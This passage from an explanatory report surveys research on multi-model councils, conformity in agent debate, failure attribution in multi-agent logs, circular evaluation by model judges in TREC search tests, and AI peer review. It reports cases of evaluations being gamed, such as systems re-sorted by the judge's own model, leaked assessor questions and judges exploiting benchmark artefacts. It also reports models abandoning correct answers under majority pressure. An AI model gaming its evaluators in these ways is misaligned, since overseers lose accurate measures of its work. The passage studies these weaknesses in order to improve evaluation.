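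Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that a private answer doesn't prove what a model believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for more direct evidence in models' internal activity and found that agents that yield to a unanimous majority still represent the premise behind their original answer. A council member can therefore stop mentioning an objection while still holding information about it internally.

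The chair can't identify these cases by looking for hesitation. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer had given it an average probability of 90%, and they gave the wrong answer that replaced it 92%. In the same experiments, repeating one assertion in the prompt could sway a model about as much as a real majority, so some of what looks like social pressure may just be a response to repeated text.

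Recent models don't always change their answers after discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees that included versions of GPT-5.6 discuss 50 political and social questions. When told to be friendly, members reported strong agreement in at least 70.7% of their replies, compared with at most 19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet members kept their original choice in more than 92% of cases. These questions have no correct answers, so keeping a choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a heated transcript is poor evidence that the members tested one another's views.

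### When most members start out wrong

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) studied groups of 6 to 24 small models that answered a multiple-choice question and then had three chances to revise. Before each revision, the members saw how many of their peers had chosen each option. When most members started with the right answer, the group's final choice was right 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run and the questions. When most started with a wrong answer, the final choice was right no more than 36% of the time.

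The tipping point is below one half because members that are wrong don't all make the same mistake. On average, 61% of them chose the same wrong option. If a share p of the group is right, the right answer is the most common one when p > 0.61 × (1 − p), or when p is above about 38%. Hu also accounts for the slightly lower confidence of members that are wrong and gets 37%, close to where the groups in the experiment tipped.

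A simple vote would usually have got these questions wrong too, but discussion also creates false unanimity. If a council splits four to two on its first answers, the user can see that something needs checking, but if the two dissenters then join the majority, the user sees six votes for the same mistake. A council should at least record its first votes and show them beside the final answer.

Larger groups were no better at recovering from a bad start. A group of different models also did worse than its best member, scoring 60% to 66% on one set of questions when that member alone scored 71% to 77%. One would expect this if the models' mistakes are correlated before discussion, as Kohli found.

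Discussion can even produce a bias that the members didn't have. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a game in which pairs earned points for choosing the same word. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi models settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama models settled on "his", although the individual models had started with nearly identical preferences. When a large enough group reached a consensus, it was always on the same word.

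Hu points out that letting members change their minds only when the change is an improvement is no easier than knowing the answer. A change does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a program that blocks harmful changes has to recognise which original answers were right.

Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, its probabilities and its internal activity could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each signal's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. In Hu's simulations, a filter needed a score of about 0.96 to stop groups from settling on wrong answers to the hardest questions.

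These groups exchanged only vote counts, which is a serious limitation because a correct minority persuades mainly through good arguments. Even so, seeing their peers disagree helped models keep right answers, which they abandoned about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimous as when they were divided.

### When discussion helps

Some studies report gains from discussion. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models answered questions about culture, exchanged feedback once and answered again. In 19 of 21 settings, they did better than they had alone, by an average of 7.05%. *WISE* (2025) also reports gains on problems that combine text and images, using a debate in which some models propose solutions and others criticise them.

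Much of the conflict between studies arises because they compare discussion with different alternatives. The cultural study's figure compares it with one model working alone, which has fewer attempts at the question. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of groups of models. The group had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did no better than combining several separate answers.

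In one of the nine studies, average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 74.7% for a vote on five agents' first answers, and 71.5% after those agents debated. Voting therefore produced the whole gain over a single answer, and debate reversed some of it.

Debate also costs more than the number of members suggests, because each member has to read what the others wrote. If K members talk for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the discussion uses as many tokens as

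KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is now the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. For five members, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 answers. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote on 20 separate answers.

The other main difference between the studies is whether members have different information. If they all read the same prompt, their messages can't add evidence that isn't in the prompt. Discussion might still help a model notice something it had overlooked, but so might another attempt. When each member has a different piece of the evidence, members can combine the pieces through discussion but not by voting.

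In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the evidence a group shares points to the wrong option, and only one or a few members have the facts that point to the right one. In the 1980s, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups of people often fail at this because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Models have the same difficulty. When Anthropic gave four agents a decision of this kind, most families of models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, but Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85%, according to *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026). A stronger model can evidently overcome much of the problem, though it isn't clear why this one did.

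Discussion also helps more when the private clues are strong. Mansuri and colleagues found large gains from discussion on a test where each private clue ruled out one option, which gave the agent holding it a clear reason to object. The gains were small on a medical test where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the case description that all the agents had read.

In Anthropic's test, a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. If everything relevant fits in one prompt, giving it all to each member is better than dividing it among them and hoping they share it in discussion.

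Members of a design review usually read the same description, so they have little new evidence to share in discussion. Discussion is probably most useful for faults that are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. A member that missed an unguarded login file can check the rule and see that the objection is right, so r is high in Mansuri's terms. It is harder to check whether a panel has too many members, and on that question the majority's opinion is more likely to win by repetition.

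A sensible procedure would be to collect separate reviews first and list every finding. The members could then check each finding against the code or test records without seeing how many others had reported it. The AI Roundtable's members gave similar advice when they unanimously warned against easy consensus, and the experiments support their advice to collect separate first answers and keep minority opinions.

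## Models asked to find the fault in a failed multi-agent run

A model's diagnosis of a failed run is easier to check than a panel's review of its own design, for which nobody has a list of correct answers. In a multi-agent system, several language models with different jobs, called agents, take turns working on a task, and a log records what each one did. When the system fails, people can read the log, decide where the run went wrong, and see whether a model picks the same place.

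### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs. In 126 of the runs, which took at most 10 steps each, a program had assembled the team of agents. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and took up to 130 steps. All the tasks were practical questions with known answers.

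The dataset asks for the agent responsible and the decisive step. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run follow correctly, would have turned failure into success. If there are several, the earliest counts:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

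Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named one agent and one step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they all agreed. Then they checked one another's work. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

The labels are careful opinions, because the experts had to imagine how the corrected run would have gone. Their guidelines also required them to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest decisive one.

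Zhang and colleagues had models look for the fault in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log as it grows and stops at the first step that looks wrong. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the choice within that half until one step is left. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when its prompt included the correct answer to the original question.

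| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, automatic teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer provided, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time. A panel reviewing itself usually won't know the correct answer. Without it, the step-by-step method found the right step in 15.3% of the automatic teams' failures and the right agent in 26.0%, both worse than guessing. On the longest Magentic-One logs, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

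All three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but their verdicts, when totalled, correctly identified the agent that caused the most Magentic-One failures. That might be enough for someone deciding which agent to improve, but it is one result from one system with few agents.

GPT-4o also powered all the automatic teams, so it was diagnosing runs by copies of itself. Models often miss errors in their own text, but Zhang and colleagues tested other models only on the Magentic-One logs, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o was more likely to miss its own mistakes.

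### Choosing a fault from a list

Models do better when they only have to identify the type of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems with the help of six expert annotators. From 150 logs, they derived a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or inadequate checks. The annotators labelled the same logs separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

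The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. A model judge using their categories scored 0.58 against their labels, and 0.77 when its prompt also included examples. That is good agreement, but the experts had already done the hardest part by choosing the categories.

Labelling a failure is easier than finding its cause. A judge can apply a label such as "incomplete verification" just by noticing that nobody checked the answer. To find the cause, it has to decide which of several oddities mattered by predicting how the run would have gone without each one, and it may have to choose among more than a hundred steps. The kappa of 0.77 and the accuracy of 14.2% don't show how much easier labelling is, because they are different measures.

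Even labelling failures can be unreliable when judges have little information. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judges received the same definitions and often agreed on whether a run had succeeded, but disagreed about the type of failure. They saw only the system's final response and the correct answer, which is rarely enough to determine how a run failed.

### One log from symptom to cause

In one log from the paper by Cemri and colleagues, the agents had to calculate a quiz score from a list of earlier scores. They answered 130, but the correct answer is 60.

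The symptom is a wrong final number. In the log, the error starts where the agents count nine earlier scores, although the question lists only eight. None of the agents recounts the list, and the wrong total carries through to the answer. The paper's label for this failure is "no or incomplete verification".

The label is accurate, since a recount would have caught the mistake. But the lack of a recount didn't produce the number 130. By Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the miscount, because correcting it would have led to the right answer.

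*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent is supposed to catch such mistakes and doesn't, the rule assigns blame to that agent, because until then the system could still have recovered. If one agent on the quiz team had been responsible for checking the count, the decisive step would be the check rather than the miscount. Two models could give different answers about this log and each be right by one of these definitions.

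Neither definition determines whether the design is at fault. From one log, a developer can't tell whether the system needs an agent that recounts everything or whether the mistake is too rare to justify an extra one.

### Scores in 2026

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also introduced TraceElephant, a newer set of 220 failed runs from three systems. Who&When mostly records what agents wrote, but TraceElephant also includes what each agent was shown and the system's code and settings. Given this information and the correct answer, the best method that only read the logs identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the method could also re-run the system from a suspected step, step accuracy rose to 33.3%. Without the correct answer, the log-reading method identified the right step in 26.1% of cases.

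Most of the improvement over the 2025 results seems to come from fuller logs. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the information about the system, step accuracy fell to 17%, not far above the 14.2% from Who&When. They also estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's cases can't be settled reliably from the outputs alone. A panel reviewing a failure should therefore be given the agents' inputs as well as their outputs.

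No judge should be expected to reach 100%, because the experts who labelled TraceElephant sometimes disagreed. Their first separate labels scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. The better judges in the study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so today's leading models may well score higher. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) compared several methods on Who&When, and all of them were still markedly worse at finding the faulty step than the faulty agent.

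Another way to get reliable labels is to plant the fault. Who&When Pro replayed runs up to a chosen step and inserted one error there, producing 12,326 cases with a known faulty step. But planted errors can leave traces unrelated to the fault. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on one part of this benchmark had learned to look for the point where an agent's written reasoning stopped. These judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but they lost up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after that point, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

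A judge can also score well by learning where in a log the step labelled as the fault usually falls. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based only on position. It seems sensible to report any new score in this field the same way.

### Systems that diagnose their own runs

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents in a system investigate that system's failures. Each agent reads its record of the session, writes a report on its own conduct and the other agents' conduct, and then votes privately on which component was at fault. A simple tally of the votes decides the result.

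They tested this on 121 Who&When logs, where the agents took over roles that other models had played, and on two systems in which they had planted faults. One system imitates a children's rehabilitation clinic. The other imitates a trading firm with twelve agents, where the fault might be an agent inventing a corporate scandal. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agents' independent votes found the fault in 85.3% of the trading sessions, compared with 53.9% for a single outside judge using the same model. The figures were 63.3% and 17.3% in the clinic, and 55.4% and 30.6% on Who&When. The agents also did better than the outside judge with the two other models tested.

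This is the most direct evidence that a system can diagnose its own failures, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers supplied the number of faulty components, so the agents' tally always listed the right number. The outside judge apparently had to work out that number, and it scored nothing if it named a working component along with the faulty one. On nearly the same Who&When logs in 2025, GPT-4o named the right agent 51.1% of the time, close to the agents' 55.4%, when the prompt asked for one name and left out the task's correct answer.

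The agents' method also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens on the two systems with planted faults. The researchers ran the outside judge only once per case, so some of the gain may come from several votes rather than the agents' inside knowledge. A vote among several outside judges would help separate the two effects.

In the trading system, letting the agents read one another's reports before voting lowered accuracy by 49 points for two of the three models. The sessions contained a harmless oddity in one analyst's data, which most of the reports mentioned. Agents that had voted only for the component that caused the failure now also voted for this analyst, which often received the most votes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say the agents had switched from identifying the cause of the failure to identifying what was unusual about the session. On the short Who&When logs, sharing the reports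 made no significant difference.

All the agents in each test used the same model, so the panels weren't mixed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did use models from three makers, to label 1,496 failed runs as training data. All three models agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people settled the other 384. If the models share mistakes, as Kohli's judges did, some of the unanimous labels will be wrong too. No published study appears to have scored a mixed panel against human labels on this task, or had one diagnose its own failed runs.

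### From a bad run to a bad design

A fault in a run is a particular step that went wrong, while a fault in the design is a feature of the system that makes failure more likely across many runs, such as a missing check or a poor rule about who sees whose messages. Because models' outputs vary by chance, a run can fail under a good design or succeed under a bad one.

The same label in many failed logs suggests a design fault but doesn't prove one. Cemri and colleagues found that inadequate checking was also common in runs that succeeded. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues more generally that a label from a finished log can't show whether the labeled problem caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

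To test a suspected cause within one run, a developer can restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, change only that step and let the run continue. The developer needs to repeat the test because the system might sometimes succeed without the change. Suppose the unchanged system succeeds in 40% of replays from that point. One success after correcting the step would prove little, but 36 successes in 40 corrected replays, compared with 16 in 40 unchanged ones, would be strong evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a similar test by having the agent redo one step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes, though its validation used artificial cases.

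A successful correction may not identify where a failure began. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if acting on it improves the outcome, and acknowledges that this is a narrower test than finding the earliest cause. In the quiz example, a recount just before the final answer would have made the run succeed, even though the error occurred earlier.

Cemri and colleagues tested the design of ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, by changing either the prompts or the arrangement of the agents and rerunning it on a set of programming tasks. The original system succeeded on 25.0% of the tasks, the version with better prompts on 34.4%, and the version with a different arrangement on 40.6%. This is much better evidence of a design fault than any number of labels, but the percentages would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks, in which case chance could explain much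 of the gain. The new arrangement still failed on most tasks, so it can't have removed the main cause of every failure.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) connects the two levels for one part of a design, the rules for what an agent sees. An analysis agent looks for a point where information was missing or buried. If the logs are inconclusive, it edits only what the original agent saw at that point and replays the decision. It blames a rule only if the evidence also distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. A panel could use the same procedure to check whether, for example, showing members one another's votes caused a mistake.

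According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for diagnosing failures work mainly from logs, without explicit information about which agents can communicate with which. A model might then blame an agent for ignoring a message it had no way to receive.

A design review has to predict failures rather than explain them afterwards. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests this may be feasible. In one of its cases, criticism between agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident forecast without checking that the early evidence had any substance. The way the agents were organised plausibly explains both failures, but the explanations came after the results and cover only a few cases. A fair test would require the models to write down their predictions before anyone ran the systems.

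## Search tests in which the judge is part of the system judged

Search researchers have measured how a system's test score changes when the system contains its own judge. Their evidence comes from TREC, a yearly comparison of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the 1990s. In 2024 a language model did part of the judging, and one team entered a system that used a similar model to order its results. This makes the evaluation circular, because the judge, or a close copy of it, helped produce the results it scores.

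### How people grade a search, and how a model did it

The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before writing an answer) used 301 queries from Microsoft Bing's logs, such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment". For each query, a system had to rank the 100 best passages from a collection of 113.5 million. Nobody can read that many passages, so NIST pools the top 20 from every entry and its assessors grade only those. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but answers no part of it, 2 if it contains an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers it.

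Each entry's score, called nDCG, is calculated from these grades. It is the total credit for the passages the entry returned, with less credit for those further down the list, divided by the total for the best possible order. A perfect score is 1.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compares human assessors with UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's method. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to give a passage one of the same four grades that the assessors use for how well it matches a query. People graded passages for 27 queries without help from the model, and the researchers used each set of grades to rank 77 entries from 19 teams.

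The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which is the share of pairs of entries they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in 18. Tau was higher, at 0.94, when the score covered the top 100 passages instead of the top 20. On single queries tau averaged only 0.55, so the good overall ranking came from averaging, as it did for the council of 20 models.

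UMBRELA graded more leniently than people did. Of the 332 passages in the average pool, people graded 172 as irrelevant and UMBRELA only 108. Leniency doesn't affect a ranking if every entry benefits equally, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's grades could replace human ones for ranking systems in tests like TREC.

### Entering the judge in the contest

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a model that grades passages can also be used for searching, since anyone can run it on a list of results and sort them by grade. If the same model then scores the sorted list, the list will look nearly perfect, whether or not it helps the person who typed the query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of this.

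Clarke's team entered such a system, uwc1, in the 2024 track. It collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and ordered its results accordingly. UMBRELA also uses GPT-4o, but with a different prompt. The entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under those of the human assessors.

A second entry, uwc2, took the organisers' standard search results and re-sorted them by a model's grades. The re-sorting moved the results from 7th place to 3rd by UMBRELA's grades and from 9th to 4th by human grades, so putting a judge inside a system can improve the system.

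Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this by re-sorting every entry with UMBRELA's grades from the track. The searches improved according to human grades, but UMBRELA and people agreed less about which search was better, as the table shows.

| Entries compared | Kendall's tau, as submitted | Kendall's tau, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
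| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in dispute rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, tau was −0.40 after re-sorting, meaning UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. But two unrelated rankings of five systems would disagree on at least that many pairs about a quarter of the time.

The table also shows that agreement near the top was poor before any re-sorting, so circularity explains only a little of the disagreement there. People had graded only 27 queries, and re-sorting makes the entries more alike and so harder to rank. Two groups of human assessors might also disagree about systems that close, but Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have the budget to test this.

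The inflated scores are harder to explain away. After re-sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades.

### Replies and later experiments

Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the 2024 study, did not favour replacing assessors. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), he had argued that a test can't recognise a system that is better than the grades behind it, since every improvement on the grades counts as a mistake. He accepts that this is also true of human grades. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) took a middle position in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, arguing that models should save assessors' time instead of replacing them.

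Balog and colleagues also used older TREC data to compare a nearly ideal ranking, made by sorting passages by their human grades, with seven rankings made by language models. On the 2019 queries, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under the human grades, and the best model's ranking scored 0.747. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and all seven models' rankings scored higher, the best at 0.947. Six of the seven came from models other than Gemini, so this can happen even when the judge and the system are different models.

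The paper calls this a bias towards model-based search, but the comparison is uneven because the ideal ranking used the human answer key, which made its high human score circular too. The experiment shows that people and Gemini reward different passages, but measuring how much of the difference was Gemini's error would require a new group of assessors.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, used eight search models as judges and found that each tended to rank its own results first and those of closely related models next. This is almost inevitable, because when a model sorts passages by its own score and then labels the high-scoring ones relevant, all the passages it labels relevant will be at the top of its list.

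A test can now become circular without anyone trying to exploit it. According to NIST's description of one 2025 entry, GPT-4.1-mini did the final ranking, and a 2026 entry, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), lists "ensemble judging" among its main components. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), TREC's organisers combined manual and automatic assessment and checked how well the labels agreed with human ones.

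Human involvement helps less if systems can predict what the humans will ask. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which assessors wrote 10 to 20 questions that a good report on a topic should answer, and a model checked which ones each report covered. Their report-writing system, Crucible, first generated its own list of questions. For a report on lawsuits against Bayer, that list included one of the assessors' secret questions, about how much a court had ordered the company to pay a particular plaintiff.

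The team then gave Crucible inside information. One version ran the judge's checks on each sentence and discarded the sentences that failed, and another received the assessors' full list of questions. They report that leaks like these can produce near-perfect scores. Handing over the whole list is an extreme case, but a system that guesses half the questions would get part of the same advantage without anyone cheating.

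Dietz, Zendel and colleagues give the most detailed guidelines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). They advise against using a judge if the system may contain the same procedure or a close relative of it, and against counting the vote of any model that shares its origins with the system when several models vote. They also want organisers to keep the judge's identity and prompt secret and to retain some human grading. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) similarly uses models from two families, Claude and Llama, to keep the judge separate from what it scores.

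They also warn that people who see a model's grades first may simply accept them. The 2024 results are consistent with this. Agreement on single queries was 0.72 when assessors saw UMBRELA's grades and 0.55 when they worked alone, although the queries differed.

### A panel that revises its design until it approves

The same thing can happen when a panel reviews its own design. The members read a description of the design and raise objections. Someone, perhaps one of the members, revises the design to address the objections, and the panel votes again. If this continues until the panel approves, the panel has chosen which version to keep and then scored that version, as UMBRELA did in the simulation.

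Each round removes something the members objected to, so their approval rises whether or not the design improves. Some objections will be about real faults, and fixing those improves the design. Others will be about wording or features that the members happen to dislike. A fault that none of them can see draws no objection, so it stays in every version.

Suppose half of all designs are good, and in its first vote the panel approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A design that passes this vote has a 73% chance of being good (80 / (80 + 30)).

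Now suppose the developer may rewrite a rejected design up to four times. The rewrites are cosmetic, but each gives the design the same chance of approval as the first reading did. Nearly every good design eventually passes, and so do 83% of the bad ones (1 − 0.7⁵). The share of designs approved rises from 55% to 92%, although no design has improved. An approved design now has only a 55% chance of being good.

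Real panels would probably be more consistent from one reading to the next, which would slow this down. But a developer who knows the objections can aim the rewrites at them, which would speed it up. The rulebook that makes a council decide on its own amendments allows this loop, unless it limits how often someone can redraft a rejected amendment.

Publishing the first vote and the number of rounds along with the final vote would help. A second panel could take the final vote, but it would miss many of the same faults if its errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judges, concludes that extra layers of judging mostly check consistency rather than truth.

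The best safeguard is a test that was not used in redesigning the panel, such as a separate set of questions with known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents that improve themselves need deterministic checks, which a program runs the same way every time. The paper's own evidence shows how hard it is to avoid circularity. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those 15 supplied the reference scores for the other 39.

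### How many human labels a judge can save

Even if people have to label some of the outputs, a judge might reduce the number of labels needed. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out by how much.

The usual correction measures the judge's bias against human grades on a sample and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. People also grade a random sample of 200 other answers, of which the judge passes 78% and the people pass 70%. The judge is 8 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 72%. More verdicts from the judge make the 80% more precise, but not the 8-point correction, which is estimated from only 200 human labels.

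How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones for the model it is judging. With a judge, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without one. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, can do better. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can then halve the number of human labels at best, however many verdicts it gives.

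The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of each question.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its developer wants to estimate that accuracy to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Without a judge, the developer needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03², or 683 human labels. The table shows how many human labels it would need if it also had unlimited verdicts from each of several hypothetical judges.

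| Judge | Correct verdicts | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 683 |
| Passes 80% of right answers, fails 80% of wrong ones | 80% | 502 |
| Passes 75% of right answers, fails every wrong one | 80% | 427 |
| Passes 95% of right answers, fails 95% of wrong ones | 95% | 183 |

The theorem's limit is 342 labels, and neither of the judges with 80% accuracy reaches it. The last judge does much better because it is correct more often than the model it judges, which breaks the theorem's main assumption.

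In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Scoring with the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly. Larger savings are also possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, much as Feng and colleagues do, so its method also needs labels.

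Without correction, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking, which is the clearest case of Soboroff's point. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. The judge marks an answer right if it matches its own, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85.

A panel that grades its own answers is close to the case the theorem describes, because the judge and the system judged are equally capable. If the panel approves everything it writes, its verdicts carry no information, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Like Feng and colleagues' test, the theorem doesn't cover a vote on a single design. But to measure how accurate a design is, for a panel like the model in the example, people would still need to label several hundred of its answers.

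## AI-written papers reviewed by AI panels and by people

Research papers are usually judged through peer review, in which experts who didn't write a paper advise on whether to publish it. In 2025, both human reviewers and panels of models assessed papers written by AI, so their verdicts can be compared. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

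### How often human committees disagree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2021 its organisers gave a random tenth of the papers to two committees without telling either about the other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

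The two committees agreed mostly on rejections. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of disagreement from reviews at another conference, ICLR. Its simulation for 2021 matches the NeurIPS figure, so NeurIPS doesn't seem unusual.

When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of disputed papers, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, and only 7% conceded that the other committee had been right. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

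A model that disagrees with a committee on about a quarter of such papers is therefore doing roughly as well as a second committee would. That level of agreement doesn't make the model's decisions right. Whether a paper deserves a place at a conference is partly a matter of taste, but the correctness of a proof isn't, and two committees can both accept a paper whose proof is wrong.

### Agents4Science

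Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper and used AI for the first round of reviewing. The organisers describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

The organisers received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 separately scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6, using the same instructions. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

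| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini may look like a poor reviewer only because it is lenient, which needn't affect how it ranks the papers. The correlation between each model's scores and the experts' scores matters more. Bianchi and colleagues don't report it, but anyone can calculate it from the scores, which are all public on Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page.

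The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Some of this presumably reflects real differences in quality between papers. The organisers had also used older ICLR papers to refine the models' shared instructions and bring their scores closer to those of human reviewers, so the models' agreement with people is partly a result of that refinement.

The experts seem to have rated the 79 papers lower than the panel did. The models' average score was at least 4 for every paper. Gemini can't have given any paper more than 6, so an average distance of 2.73 suggests that the experts gave many of them 3 or less. Some drop is normal after any noisy selection, because the highest-scoring papers include some that the reviewers happened to overrate.

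No expert read the 174 papers that the panel turned down, so nobody knows how many good ones it rejected. At NeurIPS, a second committee would have accepted 14.9% of the first committee's rejections. Sending a few dozen of the low-scoring papers to experts would have given a comparable figure for the panel.

### What each side noticed

The models were good at finding contradictions. All three noticed that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents. In another paper, one model noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. Sometimes a model and an expert made the same criticism, for example that a transport study covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times.

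Gemini also called one paper "technically flawless". The expert who read it suspected that the authors had left some experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones. Human reviewers also found some of the research technically correct but uncreative. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found a similar weakness in another AI reviewer, which checked facts well but struggled to judge whether a method was new.

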